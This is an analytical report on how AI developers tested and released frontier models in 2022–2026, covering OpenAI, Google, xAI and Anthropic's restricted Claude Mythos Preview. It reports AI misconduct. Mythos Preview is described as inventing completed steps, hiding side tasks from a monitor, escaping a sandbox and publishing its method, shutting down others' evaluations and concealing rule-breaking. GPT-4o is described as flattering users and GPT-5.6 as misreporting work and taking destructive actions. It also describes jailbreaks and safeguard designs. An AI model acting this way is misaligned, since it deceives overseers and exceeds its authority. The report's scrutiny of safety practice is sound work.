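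The hold may not even have achieved its purpose. The *Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot in autumn 2022, and that its leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. Anthropic was probably the competitor Altman hoped to beat. If so, Claude added to the pressure to race even though it wasn't on sale, because rivals responded to what they thought Anthropic was about to do. The evidence is secondhand, and OpenAI had other reasons to launch, but a developer can't count on a secret model having no effect on its competitors.

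Anthropic also did not turn the decision into a lasting rule. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable publicly available model.

### Caution or an unfinished product

Anthropic, with 50 people and no consumer product, would have found it hard to serve a million users in 2022, whatever it thought about safety. Its gradual release of Claude fits this explanation. It first worked with a few business partners, including Notion and Quora, then took requests for access in March 2023, and opened a public website only with Claude 2 in July. Fear of starting a race can't explain the last months before that public release, because the release of ChatGPT had already started one.

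Unreadiness doesn't fully explain Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's staff thought ChatGPT was unfinished too, but OpenAI launched it as a preview, and Anthropic could have done the same on a small scale. Fear of a race also fits the timing of the March launch, which came after the public had a comparable product. The other reason Perrigo reports, continued safety testing, is harder to check because Anthropic didn't publish what the tests found or which faults it fixed before launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Most likely, Amodei did worry about a race, and waiting was easier because Anthropic wasn't ready to sell anything.

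### What OpenAI learned from public use

OpenAI answers its critics with a form of the argument for iterative deployment, which is that a laboratory can't think of everything that millions of people will try. The launch of ChatGPT was good evidence for this. Within days, users had found jailbreaks such as asking the chatbot to play a character with no rules, and OpenAI said it used lessons from ChatGPT, as well as from its expert testers, to prepare GPT-4. Some of the GPT-4 safety work that compares well with Anthropic's silence therefore depended on the launch that CSET criticised.

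But OpenAI could probably have learned much of this from the 100,000 users it expected. It let in far more people once demand grew, and that popularity led to the commercial race. A company that launches a product to learn about its flaws should also make sure its safety staff know about the launch.

Microsoft's experience in India shows the risk of relying on feedback. In November 2022, a user there complained on a Microsoft support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sydney was rude and misbehaving. Eleven weeks later, Microsoft launched the new Bing to a much larger audience, and users encountered similar behaviour from a chatbot also called Sydney.

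## Shortened testing and late safety reports in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risk on GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, in one week. Over the next 14 months, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a major model without a safety report on launch day.

A short testing period limits what a developer can find out before release. A late report keeps outsiders from checking the findings, but it doesn't prove that testing was short, because the developer may have been slow to write up the results.

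### GPT-4o's week of tests

In July 2023, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test new models for safety before release. OpenAI then wrote its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the policy. Three people familiar with the launch told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

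OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and said this was enough time to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and had booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The company also held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

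The fallback is the best part of this defence, because a test can change a release only if the developer has an alternative if the model fails. OpenAI had arranged one in advance, so the party doesn't prove that OpenAI would have released the model whatever the tests found. The defence is weaker on timing, since the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. Even the team member who defended the tests called the timing "squeezed" and said that the team had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

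### Days instead of months

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to evaluate its latest models from months to days. The article, which Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, relied on eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said it had "relatively little time" with o3, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

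One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. If so, a one-week test could have missed them, unless testers had become much faster since.

The article also reported that OpenAI had only partly kept a promise to test customised versions of its models, for instance by fine-tuning a model on virology data to see whether it could then help someone make a virus more transmissible. A test of the ordinary model may underestimate what a determined user could get out of it. OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, weaker model for this purpose and had never reported such results for newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini.

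OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, that there was no agreed method for the fine-tuning tests, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In response to a complaint that testers often received an earlier snapshot of the model, it said these snapshots were "basically identical" to the models it released.

Within days, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing off its promise on fine-tuned models (CyberScoop, *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*). As part of the revision, OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025)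 in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

OpenAI published o3's system card on April 16, the same day it released the model, so the publication date alone would not have indicated a problem.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an update that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

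OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release. The update combined several changes that had looked useful separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought afterwards that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test had seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

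OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the numbers over the testers' impression and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI gave no indication in its account that the testers ran out of time. Another month of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good scores, so the length of testing explains little about what went wrong. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

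The episode supports one part of the case for iterative deployment, because within three days of the rollout's start, real use exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But OpenAI learned of the fault by giving the update to all its users, and it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google, OpenAI and others had also promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them. Developers including Google and xAI promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about their risk assessments. These promises set no deadline for a report.

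| Model | Public release | Safety report | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025, as a preview | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No system card | None published |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | None by July 17; a card came later | More than 8 days |

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model, but the newsletter Transformer noted that the announcement didn't use the word "safety". On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Two weeks later Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it said that it would publish a detailed technical report once per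 model family, after general availability. The longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the preview.

Google denied breaking its promises, and its argument depends on whether a preview counts as a release. The public could use the preview, with some limits, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students, so calling it a preview did little to reduce the number of people exposed to any fault. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute had helped test the model, which it had not confirmed or denied when asked in April.

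Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, offered two explanations for the thin report. Google might not have finished its testing, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. If testing was unfinished, Google released the model before knowing its risks; otherwise, it only failed to disclose what it had found. Google's statements support the second explanation, but outsiders could do little to check them using the six-page card.

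OpenAI said it published no report on GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", since o3 and another reasoning model, o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Read literally, the White House promise covered only models beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI may have kept it. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks below the company's danger thresholds. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

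SplxAI, a firm that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases on a financial-advice chatbot. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, because SplxAI reused instructions written for the older model. SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new ones. Many businesses would also have reused their old instructions at first, and OpenAI could have warned them in a report.

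OpenAI published some safety results when it later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3, but 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks. OpenAI also opened a website for such results, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI could probably have published a short list of scores in April without a full system card.

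xAI gave no reason at all for releasing Grok 4 without a report. It didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". Users meanwhile found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had investigated and changed the model's instructions, which it published.

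xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) later listed some results for Grok 4 beside those of its successor. Grok 4 answered 55% of questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against a human baseline of 22%. It also lied in 43% of cases on a test that pressures models to lie. xAI's customers lacked this kind of result in July 2025, though these scores don't show that Grok 4 was too dangerous to release.

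In August 2025, xAI published a safety policy and then broke it with its next coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

### Whether faster testing is worse testing

The developers' best argument is that the length of testing doesn't show how thorough it was. Software can ask a model thousands of questions in the time a human expert needs to ask a few. Developers can also test during training and reuse tests from earlier models, which leaves less work once the final version is ready. A small update to a familiar model should also pose fewer new dangers than a new model.

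Some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI prepared its GPT-4o tests weeks ahead, so the single week understates the work. xAI evaluated Grok 4.20 throughout training and reused several thousand harmful requests from Grok 4. Short tests can also find serious flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours in 2026 to find jailbreaks for the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither newspaper report on OpenAI's shortened testing identified a catastrophic harm that longer testing would have prevented.

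But automated tests only cover problems that someone has already thought of. With the sycophantic update, the only warning came from people who had talked to the model. Fine-tuning tests need specialist data and outside experts, so they are among the easiest to drop when time is short, and OpenAI had cut them back. After finding a flaw, a developer also needs time to fix it and test again.

The argument that small updates need less testing is even weaker. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a routine change of this kind, and OpenAI concluded from it that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

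Testing times are most informative when the tests are similar. Testing took six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for o3. The drop is worrying because o3 was the more capable model and OpenAI had also reduced the fine-tuning work. It would be much less worrying if OpenAI had run all the same tests faster.

### What California requires at release

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has set a deadline for some developers' safety reports. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning.

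Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

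These definitions would have closed two of the gaps that developers relied on in 2025. "Deploying" a model means making it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a public preview like Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably count. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 would also fail if the model was above the computing threshold, because the law applies whether or not the developer has a stronger one.

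The law sets no minimum testing time, however, so a developer could comply by publishing an honest summary of very brief tests. A report could also comply without mentioning flattery, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers lowered the maximum from $10 million while debating the bill, according to a State Assembly analysis.

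In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, by not following its own safety framework for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

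### Release-day reports in 2026

The clearest case of a late safety report in 2026 came from xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). handyai's *Model Drop*, a review published the next day, noted that there was no model card. The company dated its card July 14, six days after the launch. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53, and the dates support that argument if Grok 4.5 was above the law's computing threshold.

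The card contained information that customers and defenders could have used on the first day. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 80.4% on a test of building working exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 73.7%. The card also reports that the released version refused most cyber requests that were clearly harmful. Its table of contents has no section on loss of control, which was one of the two main risks in the Grok 4.20 card three months earlier.

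A six-day delay is still a large improvement on Grok 4, for which xAI had published nothing eight days after release. The Grok 4.20 card, dated April 7, states that the model was already public but doesn't give its release date. SpaceXAI also published a card for Grok 4.6, which it put on the European market on August 12, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

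OpenAI appears to have done better with GPT-5.6, which became generally available on July 9. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) contrasts Grok 4.5's missing card with a detailed one for GPT-5.6, which described the model claiming to have done work it hadn't and taking destructive actions. This is weak evidence, because Park writes for a news site that credits its articles to AI "minds".

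Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in the same week. The Center for AI Safety newsletter that relayed the complaint against SpaceXAI mentioned no similar complaint against Meta, but that doesn't show that Meta published a report on time. These cases also don't show whether Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 models came with reports on release day.

The duty to publish may not last, because a lawsuit by SpaceXAI could undo transparency laws in three states, Transformer reported in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports such laws, thought the company would probably lose, but feared that a win would also prevent Congress and other states from passing similar laws.

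## Claude Mythos Preview: a model kept from the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, so the company gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it could barely measure the harms it feared. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview, and some of it came from outside Anthropic.

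The public had already heard of the model through a draft blog post that leaked in late March because of human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

### The 24-hour review

By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for a month. With earlier models, the company had let staff use a new version as soon as it did well enough on tests during training. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company waited 24 hours before putting the first usable version in its agentic tools, which let a model run commands and edit code by itself. During that time, it looked for signs of misalignment, or aims that a model's developers don't want.

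During those 24 hours, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The model refused to steal anything, and the testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But they found that it sometimes invented steps it claimed to have completed, and that it was better than its predecessor at doing a side task without a monitor noticing. Research leaders reviewed the results and opened the model to staff on February 24.

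The review missed the worst problems. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When an employee asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. Anthropic changed the training in response and saw nothing as severe from the final version.

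Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. It partly blamed the short testing window, which had led testers to focus on the most obvious failures. The tests also couldn't reproduce the long working sessions in which the problems appeared, and more time alone would not have fixed that. Like OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic learned a lot about its model by letting people use it, but the people at risk were its own staff and a few outside pilot users.

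The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients to more dangerous places.

### What the model could do

A software flaw becomes much more dangerous once somebody writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to steal data or take control of a machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete exploits worried Anthropic most and was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

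Anthropic's most striking comparison used flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The result is less dramatic in light of details in the system card, which puts the number of attempts at 250. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

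The model also solved every puzzle Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

Some of the flaws the model found had gone unnoticed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's search of that system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues also describe engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, so other developers were likely to reach it too.

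*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides the best independent evidence. On expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

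The model could not finish another simulation, of industrial control systems. The networks also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. These results confirm an improvement, though a much smaller one than the jump from two exploits to 181 suggests.

### A decision outside the written policy

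Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, but it presented the restriction as its own decision. A footnote in the system card says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic had revised that policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, in February.

The card shows why Anthropic's policy would have allowed a general release. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned models and automated research, while it covered cyberattacks in a separate chapter. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and for new weapons it expected this to hold even after a general release.

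Anthropic's leaders were therefore stricter than their policy, which didn't require them to withhold the model for the ability that worried the company most. People who write a policy can cover only the dangers they think of. Anyone who checked only whether Anthropic had complied with its policy would have missed this decision.

But it is harder to hold a company to a judgement than to a rule. A good rule states in advance which test results lead to a hold and what has to change before it ends. Anthropic gave only a general condition, that it would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had yet to develop robust enough safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5,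 a public model of the same class with new safeguards. These may have been good enough, but Anthropic's announcements had set no measurable standard for outsiders to judge them by.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

The April announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 launch partners. They were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

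The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to be ready by then.

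### What the partners found and what got fixed

In a progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. This is the project's best-known result. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of the flaws. Anthropic published only totals and examples because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check the count. Anthropic also didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

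Some news reports confused this figure with results from a separate project. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* attributed the flaws to 1,000 open-source projects and said that only 97 had been patched. Anthropic had scanned those open-source projects itself and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were real and correctly rated high or critical.

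Mozilla says in *The zero-days are numbered* that it found 271 flaws in Firefox with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed them all in Firefox 150, which it released in April. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

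This is the strongest result of the head start, because a named company found the flaws in its own product and users got the fixes. Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the advantage was in finding so many at once.

Open-source software did much worse. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of reported flaws. He counted 26,153 findings, of which 10.5% had reached the ledger and 0.8% were marked as fixed (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). These percentages cover only Anthropic's open-source scans, not the partners' 10,000 flaws. They may be too low, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches (about 1.6%) while its ledger showed 202. Garrity suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly.

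The latest figures are on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on November 2. They include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Anthropic's open-source scans | May 22 | September, as counted by Garrity | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 rated high or critical | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
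| Patched | 75 of those 530 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard | 629 |

Anthropic doubled the number of reports between September and November, but by November maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws. In May, they had patched 14% of the most serious ones. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. A patch also protects users only after they install it. Anthropic's reviewers were slow too, and Garrity found 18 flaws that were already fixed when Anthropic reported them.

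Garrity also found that the model exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that had both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's ratings in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' view probably deserves more weight, since they know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

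It is hard to tell whether the head start prevented any attacks. In an August podcast, Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), Garrity discussed figures for the first half of the year. Reported flaws had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited had not. This could mean that the restriction worked or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. The period also ended only three weeks after the first public release of a model of this class, which is too short a time to judge.

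### Cheaper models and the same flaws

Soon after the announcement, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they recovered much of the same analysis. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured, according to *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system of tools and expertise around a model, which his company sells.

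However, his team had first isolated the relevant code. In evelinag's forum thread *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), one reader objected that the models had also often received hints about what to look for. Another replied that good security software supplies such hints anyway. Even so, a model that is given the faulty code has skipped most of the search. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second group also questioned whether these discoveries needed Mythos Preview, but that neither group disputed the model's overall performance.

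Anthropic conceded part of the point in May, when it wrote that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws. It maintained that they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Fort's result therefore weakens the case for restricting a model that finds flaws, but not one that writes exploits. It also means defenders outside the project could have started looking for flaws with the models they already had.

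Other large developers were close behind. The UK institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level to Mythos Preview, according to *Firefox zero day Mozilla says Claude Mythos found 271 bugs*. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. This version outperformed GPT-5.5, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic had predicted that the rest of the industry would catch up in 6 to 12 months, but its lead over its closest rival may have been much shorter.

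### Marketing or a shortage of computing power

As with GPT-2, critics suspected that Anthropic was calling its model dangerous to advertise it. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate in April over whether the company was building hype for a fairly normal advance. The announcement did attract attention, and within hours the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about the model.

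The critics had a good argument in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic couldn't describe them. Garrity, whom CSO quoted at the time, saw "very little concrete data" and could attribute only one publicly catalogued flaw to Project Glasswing.

Anthropic had partly prepared for this objection. It published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of documents describing some of the flaws, and promised to release the documents once disclosure was over. Anyone can then check that the company had them in April and hasn't changed them since. Mozilla's fixes and the UK tests supported the central claim within weeks. On the first day, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

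The evidence since April shows that the model was unusually capable and that Anthropic overstated how serious many of the flaws were. It can't show whether anyone at the company also welcomed the publicity, which a person could do while sincerely fearing attacks.

Some people also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone. At the prices given in *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, the flagship that Anthropic sold to the public from late May. This gives the suspicion some support, since a high price suggests that a model is expensive to run, but the price may also reflect what banks and software companies are willing to pay.

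A company short of chips can also raise its price further or cap each customer's usage, without choosing customers by how much damage an attack on them would do. Anthropic instead gave away usage and then quadrupled the number of partners. In June it sold Fable 5 to the public at less than half Mythos Preview's price, so any shortage had eased by then or wasn't decisive. Outsiders don't know how much spare capacity Anthropic had in April. If it had little, it gave up fewer sales by withholding the model, and the decision is weaker evidence of its commitment to safety.

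### Who got in

Most of the named launch partners were very large companies. Brett Goldstein argued in the *New York Times* that the model put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage in cybersecurity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a further advantage because partners could use the model through these three companies' cloud services.

Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration access, because a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But such repairs don't protect software that a hospital or a small company wrote for itself. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year targeted a company with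 fewer than 1,000 employees.

Axios argues that such companies can protect themselves without the most advanced models. If so, being left out harmed them less than the critics feared. But Anthropic wrote in June, when about 200 organisations had the best tools, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. In October it moved the project's members into a wider program with three levels of access that qualifying security teams can apply to join.

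Some unauthorized users also got past the restriction. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, reportedly using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI data company. They could use the model but didn't have a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

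The breach mattered more because the preview's classifiers monitored for cyber misuse but didn't block any requests, so that trusted defenders could work freely. The safeguards therefore depended heavily on Anthropic knowing who its users were. Adding smaller organisations makes the head start fairer, but it also creates more accounts that an intruder could steal.

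## Claude Fable 5: public release, withdrawal and return

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. On June 9, 63 days later, it made a slightly stronger model generally available as Claude Fable 5. It also gave Project Glasswing partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

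| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | On general sale | Open to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | US government approves a set of US organisations |
| July 1 | Back on general sale worldwide | Back for those US organisations, others still waiting |

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival model). When a classifier catches a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead.

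If a customer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a browser flaw, for example, a probe screens the exchange. The probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, and it passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model. That model considers the probe's verdict and decides whether to stop Fable 5 from answering. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 and the customer sees a notice about the switch. Software that uses the API gets a refusal and a reason by default, but its developer can turn on the same rerouting. Anthropic described these steps in the system card for the two versions.

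The switch greatly changes what an attacker could get. When Anthropic tested the models on Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88% of attempts, compared with 71% for Mythos Preview and 9% for Opus 4.8.

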